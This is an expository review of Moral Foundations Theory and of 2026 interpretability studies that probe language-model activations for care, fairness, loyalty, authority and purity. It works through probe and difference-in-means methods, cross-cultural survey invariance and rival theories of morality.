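# Moral foundations inside language models: structure in activations across models, languages and cultures

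## What moral foundations are and how activations are read

In 2004, Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed Moral Foundations Theory, a social psychology theory of why people and societies disagree about right and wrong. It holds that moral judgment rests on several distinct intuitive concerns, usually care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Computer scientists have since used its categories to study large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can ask a model moral questions and score its answers, or search for the five concerns in the numbers the model computes while it processes a sentence.

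*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman" as a test pair. A researcher runs both sentences through a model and compares the activations. These will differ because one word has changed, but it is hard to tell what the difference represents. It might represent betrayal in particular, as opposed to cruelty or disrespect. It could also represent only moral content in general, or just the unpleasantness of the word "betrayed".

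### The five concerns

*A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) sets out the theory's four claims: people are born with some of the groundwork for morality, their culture shapes it, they usually make moral judgments quickly and without deliberation, and those judgments have several independent sources. The theory describes how people judge, without assessing whether they judge well. Psychologists still argue over parts of it.

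The examples below paraphrase scenes from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing that Scott Clifford and colleagues published in 2015. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* includes a sample of them. The purity scene is unusual because it has to be disgusting without harming anyone, which limits the options.

| Foundation | Concern | Example of a breach |
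|---|---|---|
| Care | Physical or emotional suffering | A woman remarks aloud on how fat another woman looks in her jeans |
| Fairness | Cheating and unjust treatment | A boy jumps the queue because his friend works there |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's group | An American ambassador in Britain jokes about how stupid Americans are |
| Authority | Respect for rank and tradition | An employee tries to undermine all her boss's ideas in front of others |
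| Purity | Degradation and the sacred | A morgue worker eats pizza off a dead body |

The theory calls care and fairness individualizing foundations, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity binding foundations, which hold groups together. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) traces this grouping to a 2009 paper by Jesse Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek. In surveys, the grouping appears as correlations between people's scores. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) uses answers from 1,282 Norwegians as a human baseline. Their care scores correlated much more strongly with their fairness scores (0.61) than with their authority scores (0.18).

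The list of foundations has changed. Haidt later added liberty, which concerns the resentment people feel towards those who dominate them; its vignette describes a man who forbids his wife to wear clothes he has not approved. In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues split fairness into equality, which concerns equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, which concerns reward according to merit. Studies of language models follow different versions of the list, so "fairness" does not mean quite the same thing in all of them. Reblitz-Richardson uses the original five plus liberty. Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, label equality and proportionality separately and have no label for fairness. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, average the two back together when they score a questionnaire.

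The boundaries between foundations are also blurry, and the case of the betrayed woman could fall under loyalty or fairness. Trager and colleagues define loyalty in terms of cooperation within a group, and the loyalty item that *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) reprints from the standard questionnaire is about someone who betrayed "his or her group". One woman is not obviously a group, so her case may not fit loyalty. In the extract that Zangari and colleagues print from a widely used dictionary of moral words, "betray" is listed under cheating, the vice opposed to fairness, but Trager and colleagues count cheating among the vices opposed to loyalty. If a model's numbers for betrayal fell between fairness and loyalty, that would not clearly be a mistake.

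### From a sentence to a direction

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a series of processing steps called layers, each of which revises them using the surrounding text. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each activation.

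A four-word sentence thus yields several activations at every layer, and a researcher usually wants only one. Reblitz-Richardson averages over all the tokens. Yu and colleagues keep only the activation at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. Both methods give a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions, or more in larger models, and the researcher can test whether sentences about betrayal lie to one side of that space.

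A linear probe is the simplest tool for this. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and classifies the sentence as moral if the total is positive and neutral if it is negative. Training adjusts the weights until the probe classifies the labelled examples correctly, and the researcher then tests it on new sentences. To detect specific foundations rather than moral content in general, Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trains a separate probe for each foundation, using 32 sentence pairs for training and 8 for testing. Each probe has 2,049 adjustable numbers but only 64 training sentences, so many different weightings would fit the training set perfectly. Reblitz-Richardson checks for this by retraining each probe on 200 random resamplings of the pairs and measuring how much the weights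 change.

The probe has one weight for each of the activation's 2,048 numbers, so its weights define a direction in the same space as the activation. The probe's score rises fastest along this direction. A direction that separates texts about one foundation from comparison texts is called a foundation direction.

There is a way to get such a direction without training anything. Let $A$ be a set of texts about the foundation, $B$ a set of comparison texts, and $h(x)$ the activation of text $x$ at the chosen layer. The difference-in-means direction is the average activation of $A$ minus the average activation of $B$:

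$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

Dividing $v$ by its own length gives a vector $\hat{v}$ of length 1. The projection of any new text onto it is then a single number, which tells how far along the direction the text lies:

$$s(x) = \hat{v} \cdot h(x)$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers. Two sentences about betrayal have activations (4, 6) and (6, 4), which average to (5, 5). Two neutral sentences have (1, 1) and (3, 1), which average to (2, 1). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The betrayal sentences project to 7 on average and the neutral ones to 2, so the midpoint is 4.5. A new sentence with activation (4, 4) projects to 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.6, which is on the betrayal side. A sentence at (5, 0) projects to 3, which is on the neutral side, even though its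 first number equals that of the betrayal average.

Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which for vectors of length 1 is the same multiply-and-add. Suppose the betrayal direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the cruelty direction is (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so they are nearly the same direction, and a model with that geometry would have something close to one general detector for moral content. If the cruelty direction were (0.8, −0.6), the cosine would be 0, meaning the two directions are at a right angle and have nothing in common. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, unlike in two, directions picked at random are almost always close to a right angle, with a cosine typically within a few hundredths of zero, so even a cosine of 0.25 is well outside what chance would produce.

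Probes and differences in means find related but noticeably different directions. A probe can use any weighting that sorts the examples, while a difference in means captures all the ways the two averages differ. For the same foundation in OLMo-2 1B, Reblitz-Richardson reports average cosines of 0.67 to 0.72 between the two directions.

### The texts behind the directions

A difference-in-means direction is computed only from $A$ and $B$, so it depends heavily on the choice of texts, especially those in $B$. If $B$ holds neutral sentences, the "loyalty direction" will include whatever all moral sentences share. If $B$ holds sentences about the other foundations, much of that shared part cancels and the direction keeps what is specific to loyalty. Yu and colleagues compute both kinds. For their main tests, they use as $B$ a set of scenes in which someone breaks a social convention without doing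 anything immoral, which is a sensible control because it removes mere oddness from the contrast.

Their scenes are vignettes. Clifford's original set has only about 130, so Yu and colleagues had a language model write more in the same style, bringing the total to between 216 and 242 for each foundation and for the social conventions. Human experts reviewed the new items, and 39 raters judged how wrong the acts were. The raters scored the generated scenes nearly the same as the originals (3.31 against 3.45 out of 5). This suggests that the two sets are similar in severity, but it does not show that ordinary readers would sort a generated scene into the intended foundation. Yu and colleagues relied on the experts for that.

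In generated sentence pairs, the moral and neutral sentences differ by only a word or so. Reblitz-Richardson had Claude Sonnet 4.6 generate 1,200 candidate pairs like the one about the betrayed woman, filtered them automatically, and used 240, with 40 for each of six foundations. Each moral sentence is paired with a neutral one of similar length and topic, so a probe cannot succeed by detecting subject matter.

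Neither source resembles the way people usually talk, so researchers also use labelled posts. Trager and colleagues collected 16,123 English comments from 12 Reddit forums and had at least three trained annotators label each one. The annotators could also choose "thin morality", for a comment that passes a moral judgment without appealing to any particular foundation. This label is the human equivalent of "only something moral", and some moral language is that vague. The annotators leaned liberal, and loyalty, purity and proportionality were rare. Yu and colleagues test their directions only on the comments with a single, confident label, which gives a cleaner test than using all the comments.

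Foundation dictionaries are the crudest material. The second version of the Moral Foundations Dictionary assigns each of about 2,000 words to one category ("altruism" to care, "anarchy" to subversion of authority), and the later extended dictionary gives every word a score on all five foundations. These dictionaries are easy to apply, but they don't account for context and are mostly in English. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) machine-translated the extended dictionary into five languages and back, and the similarity between the original and returned words ranged from 0.68 for Arabic to 0.81 for Hindi.

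### Features learned without labels

All the methods so far start with the foundations and look for a matching direction, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds directions first, without using moral labels. It is a second, smaller network trained to rebuild a model's activations as sums of directions from a large set, with only a few active at once. For one version of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, the set holds about 131,000 directions, of which 64 are active on any token. Researchers hope that each direction, called a feature, will stand for something recognisable.

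To find out what the features respond to, Yu and colleagues take those with the highest cosine similarity to a foundation direction and search 50,000 web documents for the passages that activate each one most. A language model then describes what those passages have in common, and human reviewers check the result. Some of the labels are convincing, such as a care feature for descriptions of extreme suffering. Others are unconvincing, such as a feature filed under care that responds to writing about low-calorie, nutrient-dense food.

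### Asking a model and reading it

The older approach treats the model as a survey respondent. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 scored items, six per foundation. Half ask how relevant a consideration is to deciding whether something is wrong, and half ask for agreement with a statement such as "I am proud of my country's history." Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, put each item to GPT-3 and PaLM, two models of the time, 50 times over, starting afresh each time, and took the most common rating from 0 to 5 as the answer. (The vignettes can serve as a questionnaire as well, with the respondent rating how wrong each act is.)

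A questionnaire score measures how much a respondent professes to care about loyalty, while a probe's accuracy measures how well a model's activations distinguish sentences about loyalty from other sentences. A model could rate betrayal of one's group as irrelevant to right and wrong and still have activations that separate "betrayed" from "greeted" every time, much as a person with no respect for hierarchy can spot insolence at once. The Norwegian correlation between care and fairness describes similarities in people's answers, whereas a cosine between a care direction and a fairness direction describes similarities in the activations that texts produce. The theory's individualizing and binding groups come from patterns in people's answers, so expecting the same groups in activations requires a further assumption.

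Questionnaire answers also shift with the wording around them. Abdulhai and colleagues could push a model towards a chosen moral profile just by changing the prompt. One reason Yu and colleagues give for studying activations is that good answers might be "moral mimicry", a surface match to human phrasing with no stable organisation behind it. Activations do help address this worry, but perhaps less than one might expect. Finding separate directions for betrayal and disgust rules out only shallow mimicry, because a very good mimic of human moral talk would also need to distinguish the two to choose the right words.

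### Decodable, used, endorsed

When a probe succeeds on new sentences, the information it was trained to find is decodable, meaning that a weighted sum of the activations can extract it. This is a modest result, because the word "betrayed" was in the input and a probe that only detected nasty words would pass the same test. To test for more than vocabulary, Reblitz-Richardson wrote pairs of sentences in which each changed word is mild and the moral meaning depends on the rest of the sentence. In one pair, a woman lies to her parents either to protect her younger brother or to humiliate him. A probe could still rely on the words "protect" and "humiliate", so the stricter test trains it on some kinds of sentence and tries it on another kind that shares almost none of the changed words.

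A layer may carry a distinction that no later layer uses when the model chooses its next word. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations, most often by steering, which means adding a foundation direction while the model runs and checking whether its answers change. A change shows that the direction can influence the output, but it is weaker evidence that the model relies on that direction without steering.

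Endorsement is a third property, which neither a probe nor a projection measures. A sentence that condemns betrayal and one that recommends it could both lie far along the loyalty direction, because both are about betrayal. To find out which one a model endorses, a researcher has to examine its outputs, including the choices it makes, across enough different prompts to see whether the preference is consistent.

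## What surveys of people show about universality

If several language models from different countries all arrange the moral foundations in the same way, they might have picked up something common to all human morality, or they might have trained on much the same text. Data on people can help decide between these explanations. If people in different countries arrange the foundations differently, a shared human morality can't explain why the models agree.

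"Universal" can mean at least three things. The same categories might exist everywhere, so that people in any country treat loyalty and purity as distinct moral concerns. The categories might correlate in the same way everywhere, so that people who care unusually strongly about loyalty also tend to care about authority. Or each category might carry the same weight in every country.

Each of these can hold without the next. For example, the residents of two imaginary towns might all recognise duties to elders and rules about chastity. In Northtown, the people who are strictest about elders are also strictest about chastity, while in Southtown the two views are unrelated, so the towns share categories but not the relations between them. If every Northtowner rated chastity one point lower, the correlation would not change, because all the ratings would move by the same amount, but the town would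 give chastity less weight.

### What the theory claims

Moral Foundations Theory does not claim that every foundation is universal. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Haidt and Joseph chose the original five foundations as the best candidates from a review of evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology. In 2013, Graham and colleagues set out criteria for adding others. A new foundation should be a concern that people commonly invoke when they judge third parties, and people should react to violations of it automatically and emotionally. There should also be evidence that people are innately prepared to have the concern, and a sound evolutionary account of its origin. It should be widespread across cultures, though not necessarily universal.

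In a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Haidt, Graham and Peter Ditto quote a 2007 statement of the theory, according to which people's moral minds already have some structure before they learn anything from experience. Growing children are therefore likely to moralise certain kinds of social concern, of which there are "five or more". What counts as a breach varies between cultures. Among Brahmins in India, for example, a son commits a purity violation if he eats meat or cuts his hair in the ten days after his father's death, but in Western countries neither act shows disrespect to the father.

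Moral foundations theory predicts roughly the same categories everywhere, though cultures weight them differently. It also predicts that the foundations divide into individualizing and binding groups. This prediction has a weaker basis, since most of the data behind it came from North American and English-speaking respondents. The idea that people are innately prepared to develop moral foundations doesn't require the two groups.

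### When a questionnaire measures the same thing

Comparing countries requires measurement invariance, the property that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in different populations. Psychologists usually model an answer $x$ to one questionnaire item as

$$x = \tau + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

where $\eta$ is how much the person cares about, say, purity, which nobody can observe directly. The loading $\lambda$ is how strongly the answer responds to that concern, the intercept $\tau$ is the answer's baseline, and $\varepsilon$ is noise.

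Configural invariance, the weakest level, requires only that the items sort into the same groups, or factors, in every country. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and without it researchers can't safely compare how the foundations relate to one another. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, and researchers need it to compare average scores. These levels match the three senses of "universal" fairly closely. Claims about categories need configural invariance, claims about relations need metric invariance, and claims about weights need scalar invariance.

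One purity item compares the human body to a temple. Suppose two people in different countries have the same concern with purity, $\eta = 3$, and the loading is 1 in both countries. In one country the comparison is a stock religious phrase that people approve of partly out of habit, so the intercept is 0.8, whereas in the other it is 0. Ignoring noise, the answers are 3.8 and 3. A researcher who compared averages would conclude that people in the first country care more about purity, even though the whole difference comes from their response to the phrase. A failure of invariance may come from a fault in the theory, or only from the wording or the translation, so it doesn't show that people somewhere lack a foundation.

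In the English version of the original questionnaire, a five-factor model fitted the answers better than models with one or two factors. Studies in other countries often found the same ranking, but even the five-factor model fell below conventional standards of fit. *An Investigation of Moral Foundations Theory in Turkey Using Different Measures* reports such a result for 1,432 people, who answered three independent translations. When the researchers did not fix the number of factors in advance, they found three, which did not match the individualizing and binding groups.

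Atari and colleagues also cite a test of a 20-item short form on students in 27 countries. In each of the nine countries where the researchers first tried the five-factor model, it produced at least one correlation above 1 between foundations. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, and an estimate that does usually means that the model has more factors than the answers support. But the short form has only four items per foundation, and the researchers could not shuffle the order of the items, which may have inflated the correlations. The result is therefore clearer evidence against the questionnaire than against the theory.

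Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, reported more favourable results from a short form of the questionnaire in 30 societies. They found the five factors both in WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and in the rest, but the loadings differed between the two groups. This supports shared categories but leaves open whether the relations between them and their weights are also shared. Atari and colleagues object to sorting the world into two blocks. The model can fit a block well overall but fit some of its countries poorly.

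### A new questionnaire in 19 countries

To build a replacement, Atari and colleagues wrote 116 statements and tested them on people in India, the United States, Iran, Ecuador and China. They then gave the best 50 to 3,902 people in 19 other countries, about 205 per country, with samples balanced by age, gender and politics. The final version has 36 statements, six each for care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity.

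The statements sorted into the same six factors across the 19 countries, which supports the idea that the categories are shared. The test is partly circular, though, because Atari and colleagues dropped 14 of the 50 statements, mainly for tracking more than one foundation, and then tested the remaining 36 on the same respondents. The result shows that people in many countries can tell six concerns apart when researchers pick statements that separate them, but it is weaker evidence that people's moral thinking divides that way on its own.

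Purity was the least well measured of the six foundations. The temple statement loaded more strongly on authority (0.37) than on purity (0.21). Loadings barely differed between countries for any foundation, but intercepts differed more. A common rule of thumb allows up to 25% of intercepts to differ. Care passed easily at 5.3%, loyalty only just passed at 24.6%, and purity failed at 39.5%, mostly because of Argentina and Chile.

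The table gives average scores from 1 to 5 for five of the countries, with the clusters that the foundations formed in each.

| Country | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.38 | 3.56 | 4.37 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 4.19 | One |
| Argentina | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 3.58 | 3.67 | 2.60 | One |
| New Zealand | 3.84 | 2.61 | 3.61 | 3.22 | 3.48 | 2.58 | Care and equality; the rest |
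| Peru | 3.62 | 2.63 | 3.75 | 3.73 | 3.81 | 3.00 | Equality and purity; the rest |
| Japan | 3.03 | 2.27 | 3.14 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.63 | One |

The weight people give the foundations clearly varies between countries. Egyptians rate purity almost as highly as care, while New Zealanders rate it more than a point lower than care. Purity scores also correlated most strongly with a country's cultural distance from the United States (0.43, against 0.25 for loyalty and less for the others). Purity averages are the least comparable across countries, but the 1.6-point gap between Egypt and New Zealand is probably too large to be explained by wording.

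Religion may be a better way to group people than nationality. Muslims in the sample averaged 3.94 on purity, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45. In a model that included both religion and country, religion accounted for much more of the variation.

Atari and colleagues drew a network for each country, in which a line between two foundations stands for the correlation that remains after accounting for the other four, and used an algorithm to look for clusters. In answers from 262,629 Americans to the old questionnaire, care and fairness were almost separate from loyalty, authority and purity, as expected. In 16 of the 19 new countries, the foundations formed a single cluster. They split in two in Ireland and New Zealand, where the pattern was close to the American one, and in Peru, where it was different. Atari and colleagues conclude that the individualizing and binding groups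 depend on culture. This finding goes against the earlier view of Haidt and Graham, who co-wrote the paper.

Authority had the strongest total connections to the other foundations in 14 of the 19 countries, but the link between equality and proportionality varied a lot. In the United Arab Emirates, people who valued equal shares also tended to value reward for merit, with a correlation of 0.47 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.57). In Belgium the correlation was −0.04 (−0.18 to 0.10). A single category of "fairness" therefore suits the Emirati answers better than the Belgian ones.

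Differences in how people answer surveys could explain part of this. On the new questionnaire, agreement always counts as endorsing a foundation, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read will score high on all six. Where such people are common, the foundations will correlate with one another and may merge into one cluster, whatever the respondents' moral views. The samples are also small for this purpose, as the wide Belgian interval shows. The evidence that relations among the foundations differ between countries is fairly good, but it is hard to say how much of the difference is moral.

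### Harm as the common ingredient

Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, deny that the foundations are separate mechanisms. In their view, people condemn an act when it breaks a norm, provokes bad feeling and looks harmful, where harm means an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim. Gray's laboratory tested this by having people read sentences with made-up verbs, such as "John gished Mary", under time pressure. Participants condemned John more if he had gished Mary intentionally or if she cried. Judging an act wrong also leads people to see victims in it.

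On Schein and Gray's account, cultures share a template but disagree about what causes harm and who can suffer it. The victim might be a child, an animal, a soul or the social order. They compare the foundations to musical genres, which are useful for cataloguing songs but don't explain how people make them. They would expect the dimensions to merge, and judgments of all five kinds of breach to rise and fall together with perceived harm.

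They cite correlations above 0.87 between judgments of harm and purity, and of 0.88 between authority and loyalty in the original questionnaire's validation data. They also argue that the standard purity scenes are so bizarre that people may be reacting to their weirdness. The scene in which a morgue worker eats pizza off a corpse is open to the same objection. These correlations are a problem for the view that the foundations are separate mental systems. But a correlation of 0.87 leaves about a quarter of the variation unshared, and distinct concerns could be correlated because the worst acts tend to be bad in several ways.

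Haidt, Graham and Ditto reply that they never proposed separate organs, only a prepared tendency to moralise certain concerns. They also accuse Gray's group of weakening its claim from "all morality is harm" in theory to "harm is central" in the experiments. In one set of studies, with samples of 79 to 111 people, the researchers counted political moderates as conservatives before reporting that liberals and conservatives hardly differed. Haidt and his co-authors concede that judgments of harm are more common than other moral judgments, at least in the West, and that people imagine victims when none are evident. Atari and colleagues add that single-principle theories come from WEIRD researchers working with WEIRD populations, and don't explain why humans should have only one morality.

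Schein and Gray answer that the milder version of the foundations theory is unfalsifiable, and they have a point, because almost any survey result would fit a tendency to moralise "five or more" concerns. But as Haidt, Graham and Ditto pointed out, the theory of harm does not explain why groups see harm in different places. Jake Womick, Emily Kubin and Gray try to explain this in a newer paper. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Who is a victim?* (2026), many political disputes stem from different views of how vulnerable four kinds of target are: the environment, "the Othered", the powerful and the divine. They present this as support for a universal, harm-based moral mind. But the four kinds of victim are again several dimensions, and concern for the divine looks much like part of purity.

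### Seven kinds of cooperation

The other main rival to moral foundations theory has more categories. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) treats morality as a set of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. It derives these solutions from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what others do. There are seven: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, bravery, deference to superiors, dividing disputed goods, and respecting others' possessions.

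Two of these correspond roughly to loyalty and authority. Fairness should split into two domains, because returning a favour and dividing a disputed resource solve different problems. Care should not form a single domain, because it combines kinds of help that evolved for different reasons. Purity should not form a domain either, because avoiding disease and waste has no clear connection to cooperation.

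Curry and colleagues searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgments of the seven behaviours. Those judgments were uniformly positive, and most of the seven appeared in most of the societies, with equal frequency across the world's regions. This is strong evidence of shared approval, and it doesn't depend on how people use a rating scale. It provides little evidence of how the seven relate to each other or how much weight each carries, and a society can approve of all seven without its members treating them as separate concerns. The theory also allows for disapproval when one form of cooperation undermines a larger one, as when loyal thieves help each other rob a bank, so a true counterexample is harder to find.

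The new questionnaire only partly tests these predictions. Purity formed a factor, though not a clean one. Care formed a very clean factor, which seems to count against Curry and colleagues. But none of the six care statements mentions relatives, so respondents could not show whether they cared more about family than about strangers.

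## Detecting each foundation in a model's activations

Psychologists infer the foundations from correlations among people's answers. Researchers studying a language model can instead start with texts already sorted by foundation and test whether the model's activations differ between the groups. Two studies from 2026 do this in detail and get very different scores. Reblitz-Richardson's probes distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones almost without error for every foundation. The directions Yu and colleagues computed typically rank a moral Reddit comment above a control comment 56 to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the difference in scores probably comes from the test texts.

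| | Yu and colleagues | Reblitz-Richardson |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 14, from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba | 3, all from Ai2 |
| Foundations | Five | Five plus liberty |
| Texts behind each direction | 216 to 242 vignettes | 32 moral sentences |
| Comparison texts | 216 breaches of social convention | 32 matched neutral sentences |
| Activation | Last token | Average over all tokens |
| Method | Difference in means | Linear probe |
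| Test texts | Reddit comments labelled by people | 8 more pairs from the same set |

### From vignettes to Reddit comments

Yu and colleagues tested seven models in two versions each: a base model, trained only to predict text, and an instruct model, trained further to follow instructions. The models range from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The Llama and Mistral models come from Western companies and the Qwen models from a Chinese one.

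Most of the vignettes came from gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The prompt for emotional harm asked for single sentences of under 25 words, mostly about strangers, spread over ten everyday settings such as public transport. It ruled out physical harm, threats, authority figures and group rivalry. These exclusions keep the categories separate, since a scene with a cruel boss could belong to care or authority. They also make the scenes more clear-cut than real situations, and may lead each foundation's vignettes to feature different kinds of people.

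Yu and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction for each foundation at every layer, subtracting the mean activation on the convention vignettes from the mean on the foundation's vignettes. This guarantees that the foundation's vignettes score higher on average, even if the two sets differ only by accident, so testing the direction requires other texts. Yu and colleagues projected Reddit comments onto the directions and used the human labels only to group the scores.

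### How far apart the scores lie

Yu and colleagues compare two groups of scores using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount one would have to move the scores in one group to turn them into the scores in the other. For groups of equal size, this is the average gap between scores when both lists are sorted and paired in order. If three control comments score 1, 3 and 5, and three authority comments score 2, 3 and 7, the gaps are 1, 0 and 2, so the distance is 1.

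Whether 1 is a lot depends on how widely scores vary within each group. Activations are also much larger in some models than in others, and they grow towards the later layers, which stretches the raw distance. The standardized Wasserstein distance corrects for this by dividing by the pooled standard deviation:

$$\widetilde{W}_1 = \frac{W_1(A,B)}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{(n_A-1)s_A^2 + (n_B-1)s_B^2}{n_A+n_B-2}}$$

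$A$ and $B$ are the two sets of scores, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are their sizes, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are their standard deviations. In the example, the standard deviations are 2 and about 2.65, the pooled value is about 2.35, and the standardized distance is 0.43. Doubling every activation would double both the numerator and the denominator, so the standardized distance would not change.

Seven base models and five foundations give 35 distances, which range from 0.16 to 0.71. The median across models is highest for authority (0.39) and lowest for loyalty (0.24). Qwen2.5-7B has the highest average distance (0.59) and the highest individual distance (0.71, for purity).

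Suppose that authority comments and controls both have bell-shaped scores with a standard deviation of 1, and that the authority curve lies 0.39 higher. Draw one comment from each group. The difference between their scores averages 0.39, and since both scores vary, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The authority comment scores higher whenever the difference is above zero, which happens with probability

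$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.39}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.276) \approx 0.61$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. Yu and colleagues also measured this probability directly, and their median for authority is 0.611. For loyalty, the same calculation gives 0.57, against a measured 0.562. Even the purity result in Qwen2.5-7B corresponds to only about 69%.

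The two curves therefore overlap heavily. With groups of equal size, a cut-off halfway between the authority and control curves would classify 58% of comments correctly. It would classify 95% correctly only if the curves were 3.3 standard deviations apart.

These comments are hard to sort by any method. Trager and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model from Google, on the corpus and measured its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. BERT scored 0.40 for authority and 0.45 for loyalty. The annotators often disagreed too, at least before Trager and colleagues adjusted for the rarity of moral comments. Yu and colleagues' directions were not trained on any Reddit text, so even a model that represented the foundations well would probably get modest scores.

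### Probes on matched pairs

Reblitz-Richardson set a much easier test. He used three base models: OLMo-2 1B, OLMo-2 7B, and OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters for each token. With one probe per foundation at each layer, a 16-layer model has 96 probes. The experiments ran on a laptop, and the main set took about five minutes.

In OLMo-2 1B, every foundation's probe reached 100% accuracy at one or more layers, and the authority probe did so at all 16. The lowest score was 87.5%, for care at the second layer. OLMoE's probes started lower, with a minimum of 81.25%, but also reached 100% for every foundation.

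These percentages are imprecise because each probe was tested on only 16 sentences. One mistake lowers the score by 6.25 points, so 94% and 100% differ by a single sentence. A probe with a true accuracy of 79.4% would get all 16 right about one time in 40 ($0.794^{16} \approx 0.025$), which is the usual cut-off for the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 79% upwards. Even this interval assumes the sentences are independent, but they are eight matched pairs.

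Perfect scores are also easy to get in this design. Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes on non-moral distinctions, including verb tense, grammatical correctness and topic, with the same number of pairs, and all six also reached 100%. On an untrained copy of OLMo-2 1B, the foundation probes averaged 51%, which is chance, so they do depend on something the model learned. But once a model has learned about tense, grammar and topic, probes like these will succeed on almost any distinction found in ordinary writing.

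### Choosing the layer afterwards

Yu and colleagues report each foundation's distance at the layer where it is largest, and they choose that layer using the same comments they use to measure the distance. Even a direction unrelated to its foundation would show a larger distance at some layers than at others by chance, and this procedure would report the largest. Choosing the layer on half of the comments and measuring the distance on the other half would remove this bias.

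The procedure also skips layers where the direction reverses, meaning that the foundation's comments score below the controls. Reversals were common in some base models. They occurred in an average of 33% of layers in Llama-3.1-8B and 25% in Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 4% and 3% in the instruct versions. A direction unrelated to its foundation would reverse about half the time, so 33% is fairly close to chance. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, fairness and purity comments scored below the controls even at the late layers where the separation peaked. Qwen2.5-7B had no reversals, but larger models in the same family had many in their middle layers.

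Yu and colleagues say that a reversed layer encodes the foundation in an inverted orientation. A simpler description is that the layer's direction failed to carry over to new texts, since it always points the right way on the vignettes. Once the reversed layers are excluded, a combination can count as separated with just one layer of the right sign, so separation in all 35 combinations is less impressive than it sounds. Yu and colleagues usefully report the reversal rates, which show what the selection leaves out.

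Chance alone also produces distances above zero, because a Wasserstein distance can't be negative and two random samples from the same bell curve will differ a little. The corpus has only 323 comments labeled purity by majority vote. A sample of that size would be about 0.07 standard deviations from a large control group with the same distribution of scores, and a sample of 100 would be about 0.13 away. The medians for authority and loyalty are well above these distances, but the lowest of the 35 values, 0.16, may not be.

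To check whether their results depended on the choice of measure, Yu and colleagues recalculated all 35 values with Cohen's *d*, which compares averages, and with the ranking probability used above. The new values put the models and foundations in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.998 and 0.975. However, Yu and colleagues kept the layers they had selected using the Wasserstein distance, so they didn't test whether another measure would have led them to select different layers.

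Layer choice matters much less in the results of Reblitz-Richardson, who reports accuracy at every layer. Most of the probes for OLMo-2 1B misclassify no more than one test sentence, whichever layer is used.

### Words, length and tone

The matched neutral sentences keep the probes from relying on topic, but the probes can still rely on loaded words. In an earlier paper that uses the same 240 pairs, Reblitz-Richardson tested a classifier that counts words and ignores their order. On pairs it had not seen in training, it labelled 86% of the sentences correctly, so most of the probes' accuracy can be achieved without a language model. The remainder presumably comes from words that were not in the classifier's training data. The classifier cannot connect "betrayed" with "deceived", whereas a language model has learned that the two words appear in similar contexts.

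The earlier paper describes three further tests: withholding particular words from training, paraphrasing the sentences, and swapping loaded words between them. Reblitz-Richardson did not run these and relied instead on the pairs that differ only in mild words, such as "protect" and "humiliate". Word counting scores only 63% on that set, and probes do far better. But those pairs are not sorted by foundation, so the results are evidence that probes detect moral content in general, not that they detect particular foundations such as loyalty or purity.

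The Reddit corpus from Trager and colleagues also favors moral vocabulary. Moral language is rare, so they drew half of the comments from the 5% most similar to a list of moral words. A direction that responded to such words would do better on this corpus than on ordinary conversation.

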